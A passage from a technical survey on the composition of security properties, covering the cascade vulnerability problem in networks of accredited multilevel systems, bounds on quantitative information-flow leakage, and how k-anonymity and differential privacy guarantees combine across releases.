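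The first assumption is that termination carries no secret. In the counterexample, the first process performs an event *a* and terminates, and the second performs an event *b*. The policy allows *a* to affect termination but not to affect *b*. Each process complies on its own, but run one after the other, they can produce ⟨a, b⟩ and not ⟨b⟩, so anyone who sees *b* knows that *a* has happened. If *a* is secret and *b* is public, the composite leaks. Noce therefore requires that any event allowed to affect termination also be allowed to affect every other event.

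The second assumption is that when the first process can terminate, it can't do anything else. Suppose it can either terminate at once or perform *a* first, and the second process again performs *b*. This time *b* is the secret event, and the policy doesn't allow it to affect *a*. The composite can begin with *a* or *b*, but once *b* has happened, the first process has terminated and *a* is no longer possible. So an observer who sees *a* knows that *b* had not happened before it. When the first process ran alone, only its own termination could rule out *a*, and the policy allowed that.

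## Networks of accredited systems: the cascade vulnerability problem

The proofs so far assume that components work exactly as specified. Real computers may contain undiscovered flaws, so in the 1980s the US Defense Department graded systems by how much trust they deserved. More trusted systems could hold a wider range of secrets. Connecting systems can undermine these judgements even when every design is sound.

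### Accreditation by range

The Orange Book sorted products into classes according to their security features and the evidence that those features work. The classes, from weakest to strongest, were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Class A1 required formal verification.

The class a system needs depends on the gap between its most sensitive data and its least cleared user. *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* (Abrams, Child and colleagues, 1990) gives the official calculation, which subtracts the user's clearance number from the data's sensitivity number to get a risk index. Confidential data counts as 2, Secret as 3 and Top Secret as 5. Top Secret is two steps above Secret because losing Top Secret data would do exceptionally grave damage. An uncleared user counts as 0, a user with a Confidential clearance as 2 and one with a Secret clearance as 3.

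| Most sensitive data | Least cleared user | Risk index | Minimum class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Secret | 0 | C2 |
| Secret | Confidential | 1 | B1 |
| Top Secret | Secret | 2 | B2 |
| Top Secret | Confidential | 3 | B3 |
| Top Secret | uncleared | 5 | beyond the technology of the time |

An evaluation class describes a product, while accreditation is a manager's decision to accept the risk of running a particular system with its actual users and connections. For a system on a network, the decision includes an accreditation range, the set of levels that the system can be trusted to keep apart and label correctly. A C2 computer that holds both Secret and Confidential files can't be trusted to separate them, so its range is Secret alone. It has to label all the data it sends as Secret until a person has reviewed the data.

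The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987) extended the Orange Book to networks. Under its Interconnection Rule, a system may send information only to a system whose range includes the information's level or a higher one. If the receiver doesn't handle the original level, it relabels the information at a higher one. Each system needs only the ranges of its immediate neighbours to apply the rule.

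### Two systems and three levels

The *Trusted Network Interpretation* also showed why this rule is not enough. In its example, system A holds Top Secret and Secret information, and all its users are cleared to at least Secret. System B holds Secret and Confidential information, and all its users are cleared to at least Confidential. A link carries Secret information between them, as the rule allows.

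Abrams and colleagues describe an attack with two Trojan horses:

1. The first Trojan horse, in A, relabels a Top Secret document as Secret.
2. The network carries the document to B, as it would any Secret document.
3. The second Trojan horse, in B, relabels the document as Confidential.

A user with a Confidential clearance can now read a Top Secret document. A single system that held Top Secret data and served such users would need class B3. But A needs only class B2 and B only class B1, so the attacker may never have to defeat a B3 system, and the link between A and B adds no protection.

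This is a cascade vulnerability. *The Cascading Problem* (Millen, 1991) defines it as a case where an attacker can use the network to expose information across a range with a higher risk index than the defeated systems can withstand. Millen traces the concern to Stephen Walker and James Anderson, who raised it separately at a Defense Department workshop in 1985. The term is unrelated to McLean's "cascades", which are one-way connections.

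McCullough's parity machines leak even though both work perfectly and nobody breaks into either, whereas a cascade requires flaws. Millen points out that the cascade problem would not exist if we could trust each system absolutely within its range. If neither A nor B ever lowered a label, no Top Secret document could become Confidential, however many such systems we connected. Connecting systems therefore preserves the rule against lowering labels, but makes us less confident that the systems will obey it. The two problems need separate analyses. A proof that A's and B's designs are restrictive would not rule out a cascade, because the software might not match the design, and a network without cascades could still leak the way McCullough's machines do.

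Networks also spread risks that somebody has knowingly accepted. An accreditor may approve a system weaker than the table recommends because a mission depends on it. Once that system joins a network, it exposes the users of every other system to the extra risk. The *Trusted Network Interpretation* suggests limiting the damage with one-way connections, manual review of messages or encryption.

### Finding a cascade

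The simplest test, the nesting condition, uses only the systems' accreditation ranges, not the links between them. It requires that any two ranges either have no level in common or that one contains the other. A and B fail because their ranges share one level, Secret, and neither range contains the other.

To see why the test works, suppose an attacker lowers a document's label in one system and then lowers it further in another. Both systems' ranges include the level where the first step stopped, so the test requires one range to contain the other. The system with the wider range is strong enough to guard against the whole drop, and the attacker had to defeat it. The same reasoning applies to longer chains.

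The test is pessimistic, since A and B would fail it even without a link. It is also unreliable when levels include categories, so that neither of two levels is above the other. Millen gives an example with categories *a* and *b*, which we can describe using three systems:

- X handles Top Secret/*a* and Secret/*a*.
- Z handles Secret/*ab*, Secret/*b* and Confidential/*b*.
- Y handles all of these levels.

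X and Z share no level, and Y handles every level of both, so the network satisfies the condition. But an attacker can lower a document from Top Secret/*a* to Secret/*a* in X and send it to Y. Y may legitimately raise it to Secret/*ab* and pass it to Z, where the attacker lowers it to Confidential/*b*. The attacker never has to defeat Y, the strongest system. Leonard Monk found a stricter version of the condition that covers such cases.

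An exact test has to take the links into account. Millen draws the network as a graph with a separate node for each level in each system. The edges are the possible movements of information, and each has a cost:

- Moving to the same level in another system over a link costs 0.
- Moving to a higher level within a system costs 0.
- Moving to a lower level within a system costs 1, 2 or 3 if the system's class is B1, B2 or B3.

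The cost of a path is the *largest* cost on it, not the total. This assumes the worst, that an attacker who can defeat one B2 system can defeat every other system of class B2 or below without further effort. A path is a cascade if its cost is less than the risk index between its first and last levels. (Gritzalis and Spinellis (1998), in *The Cascade Vulnerability problem*, print this inequality the wrong way round.)

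Bistarelli, Foley and O'Sullivan (2005), in *A soft constraint-based approach to the cascade vulnerability problem*, use an example with four systems. We can give G the lowest class that its range permits:

| System | Levels | Class |
|---|---|---|
| E | Top Secret, Secret | B2 |
| F | Top Secret, Secret, Confidential | B3 |
| G | Secret, Confidential | B1 |
| H | Secret | C2 |

E and F have a link at Top Secret. Three links at Secret connect E to H, H to G, and F to G.

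The method, known as the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, starts with the cost of each direct edge and treats all other costs as infinite. It then allows paths to pass through one more node at a time. When it adds node *k*, it updates the cost between every pair of nodes *i* and *j*:

cost(*i*, *j*) ← min( cost(*i*, *j*), max( cost(*i*, *k*), cost(*k*, *j*) ) ).

In other words, it keeps the old path unless the path through *k* has a lower cost. The next table shows the costs of paths from Top Secret in E as each system's nodes are added in turn. A dash means no path exists yet.

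| Paths may pass through | To Secret in H | To Secret in F | To Confidential in F | To Secret in G | To Confidential in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no other node | – | – | – | – | – |
| E | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| E and F | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |
| E, F and G | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| all four | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | **2** |
| *Risk index* | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The network looks safe until the last step, because the attacker can reach Confidential in G only by defeating F, a B3 system. H opens a lower-cost route. The attacker lowers the document to Secret in E at a cost of 2, H passes it on, and the attacker lowers it to Confidential in G at a cost of 1. The path's cost is 2, which is below the risk index of 3. A second cascade starts from Top Secret in F, because F may send Top Secret documents to E.

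H handles a document labelled Secret correctly and nobody has to attack it, so it isn't the weak point, even though it has the lowest class of the four.

Fitch and Hoffman (1993), in *A shortest path network security model*, generalize the method by giving the attacker a budget, such as money or time, and asking which paths the attacker can complete within it. Their model also allows the resources needed for each step to be added along a path. In the example, adding would give 2 + 1 = 3, which equals the risk index, so the cascade would disappear. But the numbers only rank the classes, and the criteria don't imply that defeating a B2 system and then a B1 system takes as much work as defeating a B3 system.

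Detection is fast. With *n* computers and *a* levels, the graph has at most *a* × *n* nodes, and the algorithm above takes time proportional to *a*³ × *n*³. Horton, Harland and colleagues (1993) reduced this to *a* × *n*³ in *The cascade vulnerability problem*. When the levels form a single order and their number is fixed, *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of computers and links.

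The result is only as accurate as the graph. Suppose two systems communicate through a pair of highly trusted encryption devices. An attacker can send a mislabelled document without defeating the devices, because they deliver it like any other. But if the graph includes only the physical cables, every path passes through the devices, and the attacker appears to have to defeat them. Millen therefore adds a direct edge between the two systems.

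### Networks as components of larger networks

Millen shows that it is unsafe to treat a network as one system in the analysis of a larger network, even if the smaller network has no cascades. Suppose a system like E, which handles Top Secret and Secret, is linked at Secret to a system like F, which handles all three levels. This pair has no cascade, so we might record it as a single system accredited from Top Secret to Confidential.

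When a system like G is connected to the pair, an attacker can leak a document from Top Secret to Confidential without defeating the strong system. The attacker lowers the document to Secret in the first system, lets the strong system pass it on, and lowers it to Confidential in the third. In the simplified graph, any such leak seems to require defeating a system strong enough for the full range. Making all outside connections through the strong system doesn't help, because the attacker only needs it to relay a Secret document.

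Freedom from cascades is therefore not composable. Millen proves that a network can be treated as one system if every component that handles more than one level is strong enough for the *whole* network's range. To lower a label inside such a network, an attacker has to defeat a component of that strength, so the simplified graph doesn't overstate the effort an attack takes. This condition is stronger than freedom from cascades, and as with restrictiveness, some safe networks fail it.

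### Removing cascades

A single cascade is usually easy to remove. In the four-system example, the owners could upgrade either E or G to class B3, or cut either of H's links. Upgrading H or F would not remove the cascade. A one-way link can also help, as long as it carries no acknowledgements, since even an acknowledgement sends information back. If E has to communicate with a distant system through others, end-to-end encryption can hide the contents from the systems in between. Encryption cannot help when the attacker defeats the systems at the two ends of the link.

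Choosing the cheapest set of changes for a large network is much harder. Horton and colleagues proved that removing all cascades within a given budget is NP-complete, even under restrictive conditions. We can check a proposed solution quickly by running the detection algorithm on the changed network, but no known method always finds one quickly.

The difficulty comes from overlapping cascades. Suppose each cascade in a network depends on two weak systems, and upgrading either one would stop it. We can represent this as a graph with a dot for each system and a line for each cascade, joining its two systems. If all upgrades cost the same, the cheapest solution is the smallest set of dots that touches every line. This is the vertex cover problem, which was already known to be NP-complete. According to Gritzalis and Spinellis, Horton's group based their argument on a version of it.

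Gritzalis and Spinellis propose simulated annealing, a random search modelled on the way metals cool. The program changes a path at random and keeps the new path if it is more vulnerable. It sometimes keeps a less vulnerable one too, with a probability that falls as the search goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first fairly vulnerable path it finds. The method only searches for cascades, which was already easy, and leaves the administrator to choose how to change the network. Gritzalis and Spinellis had not yet tested it on real problems. If the random search finds no more cascades, some may still remain, whereas the exact algorithms can prove that none do.

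Bistarelli and colleagues use soft constraints, which give each possible solution a cost instead of accepting or rejecting it. Their program fills the successive positions of a path with systems and levels. An impossible step has infinite cost, and the other steps cost the same as in the graph. The solutions are all the paths whose risk index exceeds their cost. Most earlier methods report only one cascade between each pair of nodes, but this one lists every cascade, so an administrator can see which links they share.

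The program removes cascades by repeatedly cutting the link that lies on the most remaining ones, then checks whether it can restore any cut link without bringing back a cascade. In one of their examples, five links form four cascades: links 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. Cutting links 2 and 4 would remove all four. But links 2, 3 and 4 each lie on two cascades, so the program may cut 3 first. If it then cuts 2 and 4, it can restore 3. If it cuts 2 and 5 instead, it can't restore any of the three and ends with one more cut than necessary.

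Bistarelli's group describes this as breaking a "minimal number" of links, but the method guarantees only that no cut is redundant, not that the cuts are the fewest possible. The cutting is fast because it avoids the NP-complete problem of finding the fewest cuts. The group also acknowledges that listing all the cascades is NP-hard, so the method may be slow before it makes its first cut.

Links also differ in value to the organization that uses them. In *An optimization approach for the cascade vulnerability problem*, Servin Meneses therefore gives each link a weight and looks for the set of links to cut that has the lowest total weight. The method uses an approximation algorithm, so it isn't guaranteed to find that set either.

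### Whether two weak systems equal one strong one

All these methods assume that a second system of the same class or lower does not make an attack any harder. In 1989, T. M. P. Lee argued that it can make an attack much harder. If the flaws in two B2 systems have independent causes, defeating both may be about as hard as defeating a B3 system, or harder.

An attacker is much more likely to defeat two systems if they share a source of flaws. Suppose the attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in each system. If the chances are independent, the probability of defeating both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that half of each system's risk comes from an operating system that both use. The attacker has about a 0.5 percent chance of finding a flaw there and can use it against both, so the chance of defeating both is about 1 in 200. This is fifty times as high as in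 the independent case, although each system on its own is as safe as before.

Lee himself warned that independence is hard to demonstrate in practice. Abrams and colleagues add that two systems may have equivalent flaws even if they share no code, because both may implement the same flawed design. An attacker needs cooperating Trojan horses in both systems, but viruses had already shown that malicious software can reach a computer without anyone having physical access to it.

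The *Trusted Network Interpretation* lets evaluators disregard a possible cascade if coordinated attacks are unlikely, for example because the systems have no software or users in common. This is reasonable, but it requires evidence about the two systems together, which neither system's own evaluation provides. Two systems evaluated separately could each earn a B2 rating whether they run the same operating system or different ones.

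Millen argues that if staff routinely carry tapes between unconnected computers, accreditors should consider the risk of a cascade through the tapes. This is a reply to people who cited the same practice as evidence that cascades on networks were nothing new to worry about. Millen points out that it supports the opposite conclusion equally well.

### Evaluating the network as a whole

An organization can design the network as one trusted system and have it evaluated that way, instead of connecting separately accredited systems. The *Trusted Network Interpretation* lets evaluators rate the components first and then examine the combination. It justifies this by arguing that if programs can directly access only data in their own component, and each component checks every access locally, then together the components check every access in the network.

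This is a composition result, and it holds because we can judge each access separately, as with McLean's ordinary requirements on single traces. It doesn't cover what trusted programs reveal when they are allowed to handle several levels at once, which is where McCullough's problem arises.

The evaluators must test each component individually and each security mechanism across all the components that implement it. The sponsor specifies which configurations are allowed, and changes within those limits need no retesting. The requirements for covert channels are less complete. The *Trusted Network Interpretation* notes that communication between components creates additional channels, but for class A1 it requires formal analysis only of the individual components.

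A single rating can be misleading too. If a network combines two A1 systems with two B2 systems, it can't be rated higher than B2, which understates how well the A1 systems protect what they exchange with each other. Some networks also have no common owner, and Abrams and colleagues give the example of US and NATO systems, which enforce different policies and fall under different authorities. Such systems have to remain separately accredited. For networks of previously accredited systems, the Defense Department required the accreditors to sign a memorandum of agreement. Abrams and colleagues suggest that it include, among other things, the behaviour each system requires of the others and the lowest clearance of any user on the network.

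Seven years after the *Trusted Network Interpretation*, the question was still open. NCSC's *Turning Multiple Evaluated Products Into Trusted Systems* (1994) made the system's designer responsible for preserving each product's rating, as far as possible, in the larger system. A companion NCSC report, *Use of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Johnson and De Vilbiss, 1994), found that guidance was still lacking on how to apply criteria written mainly for products to evolving, custom-built systems, and listed cascading risk among the remaining problems.

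## How leakage measured in bits adds up

The scores in a cascade analysis only rank systems, so their sum has no clear meaning. Researchers in quantitative information flow instead measure leaks in bits, which engineers can add under certain conditions. This approach also suits systems that have to reveal something. A password checker violates noninterference whenever it rejects a guess, because the rejection rules out one password, but the leak is usually too small to matter.

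### Channels, leakage and capacity

The theory describes a component by a table *C*, called a channel, with a row for each secret *x* and a column for each output *y*. The entry *C*[*x*, *y*] is the probability that the component produces *y* when the secret is *x*.

Suppose the secret consists of two bits, with all four values equally likely, and a sensor reports the first bit correctly three times out of four.

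| Secret | Report 0 | Report 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

An attacker with one guess and no report is right with probability 1/4. With a report, the attacker gets the first bit right with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/2, and so gets both right with probability 3/8. The report multiplies the attacker's chance by 1.5, and the *min-entropy leakage* is the logarithm of that factor, log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585 bits.

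Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, give the general definition. Let π[*x*] be the probability of each secret before the attacker sees anything, known as the prior. The chances of a correct guess before and after seeing the output are

*V*(π) = max_*x* π[*x*] and *V*(π, *C*) = Σ_*y* max_*x* π[*x*] *C*[*x*, *y*],

and the leakage is log₂( *V*(π, *C*) / *V*(π) ).

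Shannon's measure, which gave one bit for the parity machines, can fail to show how easy a secret is to guess. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith (2009) compared two programs that leak about the same amount by Shannon's measure, but one makes the secret much easier to guess. For example, given a random 64-bit key, one program might publish the whole key if it ends in three zeros and otherwise publish only "no", while another always publishes the last nine bits. By Shannon's measure, the first leaks about 8.2 bits and the second 9. But an attacker can guess the key with probability 1/8 after running the first program, and only 1 in 2⁵⁵ after running the second. Their min-entropy leakages are 61 bits and 9 bits.

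The *min-capacity* of a channel is its highest min-entropy leakage under any prior. To calculate it, take the largest entry in each column and add these up:

*S*(*C*) = Σ_*y* max_*x* *C*[*x*, *y*].

No secret has a prior probability above *V*(π), so *V*(π, *C*) is at most *V*(π) × *S*(*C*). The two are equal when all secrets are equally likely. The min-capacity is therefore log₂ *S*(*C*), which for the sensor is log₂(3/4 + 3/4) ≈ 0.585 bits. The min-capacity is zero only if all the rows of *C* are the same.

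Information theorists call the same quantity *maximal leakage*. It also limits how much the output can help someone guess any function of the secret, such as whether a salary is above some threshold.

### Processing another component's output

If a second component *B* sees only the output of a first component *A*, the composite leaks no more than *A* does. Espinoza and Smith (2012), in *Min-entropy leakage of channels in cascade*, proved this for min-entropy leakage. (Their cascades, like McLean's, are one-way connections.) The composite produces *z* from *x* with probability Σ_*y* *A*[*x*, *y*] *B*[*y*, *z*], so the chance of a correct guess is

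Σ_*z* max_*x* Σ_*y* π[*x*] *A*[*x*, *y*] *B*[*y*, *z*] ≤ Σ_*z* Σ_*y* *B*[*y*, *z*] max_*x* π[*x*] *A*[*x*, *y*] = Σ_*y* max_*x* π[*x*] *A*[*x*, *y*].

The last step holds because each row of *B* sums to 1. The result is the chance of guessing correctly from *A*'s own output.

Espinoza and Smith also showed that the leakage of the second component gives no such bound. Suppose a secret bit is equally likely 0 or 1. A detector stays silent if the bit is 0 and raises an alarm half the time if it is 1. A relay then reports whether there was an alarm, and is right three times out of four. Alarms are rare enough that "no alarm" is at least as good a guess as "alarm" whatever the relay reports, so the relay leaks zero bits about its input. But its report raises the chance of guessing the secret bit from 1/2 to 5/8, a leakage of 0.32 bits.

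Min-capacity avoids this problem because it covers every prior. The composite's min-capacity can't exceed that of either component, and the relay's is 0.585 bits.

A component can also be safely replaced by one that processes its output further. Espinoza Becerra (2014), in *Foundations of quantitative information flow*, proved that if one channel is equivalent to another followed by further processing, it never leaks more than the other, whatever the prior and under any of the usual measures. Kawamoto and colleagues point out that this guarantee still holds for the whole system when the channel runs alongside others with independent randomness. An engineer can therefore add independent noise to one component's output without increasing the leakage of such a system.

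### Two components with the same secret

Now suppose that two components process the same secret and the attacker sees both outputs. If their random choices are independent, the probability of the pair (*y*₁, *y*₂) is *C*₁[*x*, *y*₁] × *C*₂[*x*, *y*₂]. The largest value of a product is at most the product of the largest values, so

Σ max_*x* ( *C*₁[*x*, *y*₁] *C*₂[*x*, *y*₂] ) ≤ Σ ( max_*x* *C*₁[*x*, *y*₁] ) ( max_*x* *C*₂[*x*, *y*₂] ) = *S*(*C*₁) × *S*(*C*₂),

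where the sums run over all pairs of outputs. Taking logarithms shows that the min-capacity of the composite is at most the sum of the components' min-capacities. Kawamoto and colleagues credit this result to Espinoza and Smith (2013), in *Min-entropy as a resource*.

The bound is exact if one component publishes the first bit of the secret and the other publishes the second. They leak one bit each and two together. It is loose when the components reveal the same thing, as when someone queries the sensor repeatedly and it makes independent errors:

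| Queries | Chance of guessing the first bit | Actual leakage (bits) | Sum of min-capacities (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.585 | 1.170 |
| 3 | 84.4% | 0.755 | 1.755 |
| 10 | 95.1% | 0.928 | 5.850 |

The second query doesn't help an attacker who has only one guess. If the two reports agree, the attacker would have made the same guess after the first report, and if they disagree, they cancel out. After ten queries, the bound is almost six bits, although the secret has only two bits and the sensor never reveals anything about the second bit.

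*Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* (Wu, Issa and colleagues, 2020) calls such additive bounds "weak" for this reason. It proves that with repeated independent observations of the same kind, the actual leakage approaches its limit exponentially fast. For the sensor, the limit is one bit, and the remaining gap eventually shrinks by about 13 percent per query. Calculating this rate requires the whole table, whereas the additive bound requires only one number per component.

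A loose bound can still be useful if the secret is long. Ten sensors with independent errors and the same min-capacity multiply an attacker's chance of guessing the secret by at most 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the secret is a random 128-bit key, the attacker's chance is still less than 1 in 2¹²².

### Why a realistic prior makes addition harder

Min-capacity assumes the worst prior. Kawamoto and colleagues show that adding up leakages for the actual prior instead can give too low a total. In their example, a secret bit is 1 with probability 0.9, and a component reports it correctly with probability 0.9. A single report of 0 makes both values equally likely, so 1 is still as good a guess as 0, and the leakage is zero. Two reports of 0 make 0 the better guess. Two independent reports therefore raise the chance of a correct guess from 0.9 to 0.972, a leakage of 0.11 bits, although their separate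 leakages add up to zero.

They correct the bound by adding the logarithm of the ratio of the highest secret probability to the lowest. Here the added term is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, although the secret is only one bit. A very unlikely secret makes this term large even if that secret hardly affects the attacker's chances, so they propose ignoring such secrets and adding a small allowance for the resulting error.

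For example, they consider a secret with three values, with probabilities 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50, and ten observations through the same noisy channel. The actual leakage is 0.13 bits, but the min-capacities add up to 4.11 bits. If they ignore the unlikely value, the ten leakages add up to 0.45 bits. Correcting for the slightly uneven prior adds 0.26 bits and allowing for the ignored value adds 0.03, which gives a bound of 0.74 bits.

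For any fixed prior, the Shannon leakage of two components with independent randomness is at most the sum of their individual leakages, so no such correction is needed.

### A shared mask

All these additive bounds can fail if the components share randomness. Suppose a program picks a two-bit mask *m*, with all four values equally likely. One component publishes the secret plus the mask, adding each bit modulo 2. Another publishes the mask, perhaps in a debugging log. Every entry in both components' tables is 1/4, so each has a min-capacity of log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0. But anyone who sees both outputs can subtract the mask and read the secret, so the composite leaks both bits of the secret.

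Kawamoto and colleagues give the one-bit version of this example, which works the same way as the modulo-2 machines. It violates the assumption of *conditional independence*, that for every secret *x*,

*P*(*y*₁, *y*₂ | *x*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *x*).

If the secret is 00, both components publish 01 with probability 1/4, whereas independence would make it 1/16.

Changing to Shannon's measure doesn't help, but it shows exactly how much the separate measurements miss. If *I*(*Y*₁; *Y*₂) is the information that the two outputs carry about each other, the total leakage is

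*I*(*X*; *Y*₁*Y*₂) = *I*(*X*; *Y*₁) + *I*(*X*; *Y*₂) + *I*(*Y*₁; *Y*₂ | *X*) − *I*(*Y*₁; *Y*₂).

With independent randomness, the third term is zero, so the sum of the first two is an upper bound. In the mask example, the first two terms and the last are zero. The third is two bits, because someone who knows the secret can calculate either output from the other.

Deterministic components always satisfy the assumption, since the secret fixes their outputs. For randomized components, we need evidence about how they get their randomness. For example, two programs may start their random number generators from the same seed, and no test of either program alone would reveal this.

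### Components that respond to earlier outputs

We can drop the independence assumption if we bound the second component's leakage for every possible output of the first. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) considers a second component that receives both the secret and the first component's output. If the first leaks at most *k*₁ bits, and the second at most *k*₂ bits for each output of the first, then together they leak at most *k*₁ + *k*₂ bits.

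In the mask example, suppose the log comes first and leaks zero bits. Once we fix *m*, the other component's output reveals the secret completely, so *k*₂ is two bits and the sum is correct. That component's earlier figure of zero applied only to observers who didn't know the mask.

The proof works because maximal leakage depends only on which secrets are possible, not on how likely they are. The first output may change the attacker's beliefs, but a bound that holds for every prior still applies afterwards.

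Min-capacity also accounts for the earlier example of the archive that releases a large file to anyone with the right 20-digit code. The archive leaks almost nothing on average, but its min-capacity is the size of the whole file, because some priors describe an outsider who already knows the code. When the backup system reveals the code, the sum of the two systems' min-capacities is still an upper bound on the combined leakage. However, an evaluator who sees only the archive's min-capacity would think it extremely leaky, even if no other system reveals the code.

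Makur and Singh (2025), in *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, extend the analysis to whole networks of components. They draw the system as a graph with a node for each random value and arrows from the values it depends on. Their method adds one node at a time to the set that the attacker sees. Let *S*(*V*) be the factor for the values *V* that the attacker already sees, and *S*(*U*) the factor for the new node *U* given its direct inputs. Then

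*S*(*V* and *U*) ≤ *S*(*U*) × *S*(*V*) − ( *S*(*U*) − 1 ) × *D*.

*D* measures how much the possible secrets overlap in their effects on *V* and *U*'s inputs. It is the sum of the smallest entry in each column of their joint table. The theorem requires that in the tables for *U* and *V*, the second-largest entries of the columns add up to at most 1.

In the mask example, let *V* be the masked secret and *U* the published mask. Then *S*(*V*) = 1 and *S*(*U*) = 4. *D* is zero because the masked secret and the mask together determine the secret. The bound is 4, or two bits, which equals the actual leakage. The method can handle the shared mask because the mask has its own node in the graph, and omitting that node would give the wrong answer.

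The bound isn't always so close to the actual leakage. Suppose a hidden sensor reports a one-bit secret with 75 percent accuracy, and two public displays each repeat the sensor's report, also with 75 percent accuracy. Makur and Singh's formula gives a bound of 0.70 bits, compared with 0.91 without the subtracted term, but the actual leakage is 0.32 bits. The rule for processing gives a better bound, 0.585 bits, because the displays receive only the sensor's output.

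Their graphs also can't contain loops. To analyze machines that send messages back and forth, an engineer would need a separate node for each message in each round, and each node could loosen the bound.

### What a numerical bound requires

Under a yes-or-no property, the sensor is as insecure as a program that publishes the whole secret. With a bound in bits, a designer can distinguish the two and see how much leakage an extra component could add. The bound also limits the attacker's chance of success, which possibilistic properties such as GNI do not.

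In return, the engineer has to know how likely each output is for each secret. *Pointwise maximal leakage*, which applies to individual outputs, also requires the prior, according to *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024). The engineer also has to decide what counts as success for the attacker. Kawamoto and colleagues extend their bounds to *g-leakage*, which can represent attackers who get several guesses or gain from partly correct ones.

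Composition bounds are most useful when the composite's table is too large to calculate. Kawamoto and colleagues studied Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it through other users. Each time the network changes, the sender must rerun the protocol, which gives a corrupt user another chance to identify the sender. With 25 users, the table for the combined runs was impractically large after five repetitions, but the researchers could still calculate bounds for nine.

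If even the individual tables are unknown, engineers can estimate each component's leakage from trial runs. The bounds then depend heavily on how much probability they ignore. In one set of experiments with six components and ten possible secrets, a poor choice of this amount gave bounds above 3.32 bits, the most any system could leak about such a secret.

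## How differential privacy guarantees add up

A census leaks a huge number of bits about a population but may reveal almost nothing about any one person. The number of bits leaked therefore doesn't determine whether an organization can safely publish statistics about a group. The usual standard for safe publication is differential privacy. Its guarantees weaken predictably when several releases cover the same people, whereas older anonymization methods can fail completely.

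### Two anonymized tables about one patient

In *k*-anonymity, an older method, the publisher blurs details such as age and postcode until every record matches at least *k* − 1 others on those details, but leaves the sensitive value, such as a diagnosis, exact.

Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagine two hospitals in one city that each publish such a table. Alice's employer knows her age, her postcode and that she has visited both hospitals. In the first table, where *k* is 4, the four records that match her show AIDS, heart disease and viral infections. In the second, where *k* is 6, the six matching records show AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer. Only AIDS appears in both sets of records, so the employer learns her diagnosis.

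To see how often this attack works, they took two collections of census records, one covering 30,162 people and the other 70,187. From each they drew two random subsets with 5,000 people in common and anonymized the subsets separately. For each shared person, they compared the two lists of possible occupations. With *k* = 5, the attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12 percent of the shared people in the first collection and about 60 percent in the second. It narrowed the choice to four occupations or fewer for over 60 percent of the shared people in the first collection and about 95 percent in the second.

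A larger *k* reduced the damage, while more releases increased it, at least when *k* was small. Two stricter versions of the method, which also require each group to contain a suitable mix of sensitive values, did better. They still exposed many people, because two groups with varied values can have very few values in common.

The experiment assumes that the attacker can always tell which group a person belongs to. For one anonymization method, a simple guess was right only about 70 percent of the time, so the figures may overstate the risk there. Ganta and colleagues also point out that nobody designed these methods for independent releases. Each table satisfies its own definition, as the parity machines did.

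### What differential privacy requires

Differential privacy restricts the procedure that produces a release, called a mechanism, and requires it to use randomness. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. A mechanism *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours *x* and *x*′ and every set *S* of outputs,

*P*(*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × *P*(*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

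The guarantee is called pure if δ = 0. In that case, with ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any output at most about 10.5 percent more likely. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's data and thinks Alice is equally likely to have cancer or not. After seeing the output, the attacker can be at most 52.5 percent sure either way.

The number δ allows for rare failures. A mechanism satisfies the definition even if it publishes the whole database with probability δ and nothing otherwise, so δ has to be tiny. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) suggests a millionth or less.

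A hospital can publish its number of cancer patients with pure differential privacy by adding random noise of average size 1/ε from a Laplace distribution. For ε = 0.1, the published number is off by 10 on average. The noise also protects against comparisons over time. In Steinke's example, an employer sees the exact number of employees in cancer treatment rise on the day a new worker starts, and can infer that the new worker has cancer. If each count has its own noise, the difference between two counts is noisy too.

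### Basic and advanced composition

Suppose that *k* mechanisms with independent randomness satisfy pure differential privacy with parameters ε₁, …, ε_*k*. For any neighbours *x* and *x*′ and any outputs *y*₁, …, *y*_*k*,

*P*(all outputs | *x*) / *P*(all outputs | *x*′) = ∏_*j* *P*(*M*_*j*(*x*) = *y*_*j*) / *P*(*M*_*j*(*x*′) = *y*_*j*)
≤ ∏_*j* e^(ε_*j*) = e^(ε₁ + … + ε_*k*).

The first line uses independence, and the second uses each mechanism's own guarantee. The values of ε therefore add up, which is called basic composition. Any positive values of δ also add up.

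By this rule, 100 releases at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 10. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the combined guarantee is very weak. Steinke shows that the sum can't be improved for pure differential privacy. If one person's data shifts all 100 counts in the same direction, some combinations of outputs are e¹⁰ times more likely with that person's data than without it. But these combinations occur only if all 100 noise values have the same sign as the shift, which has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

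Accepting a small δ lets us ignore such outputs. In 2010 Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved the *advanced composition* theorem. For any δ′ > 0, *k* mechanisms that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (ε\*, *k*δ + δ′)-differentially private, where

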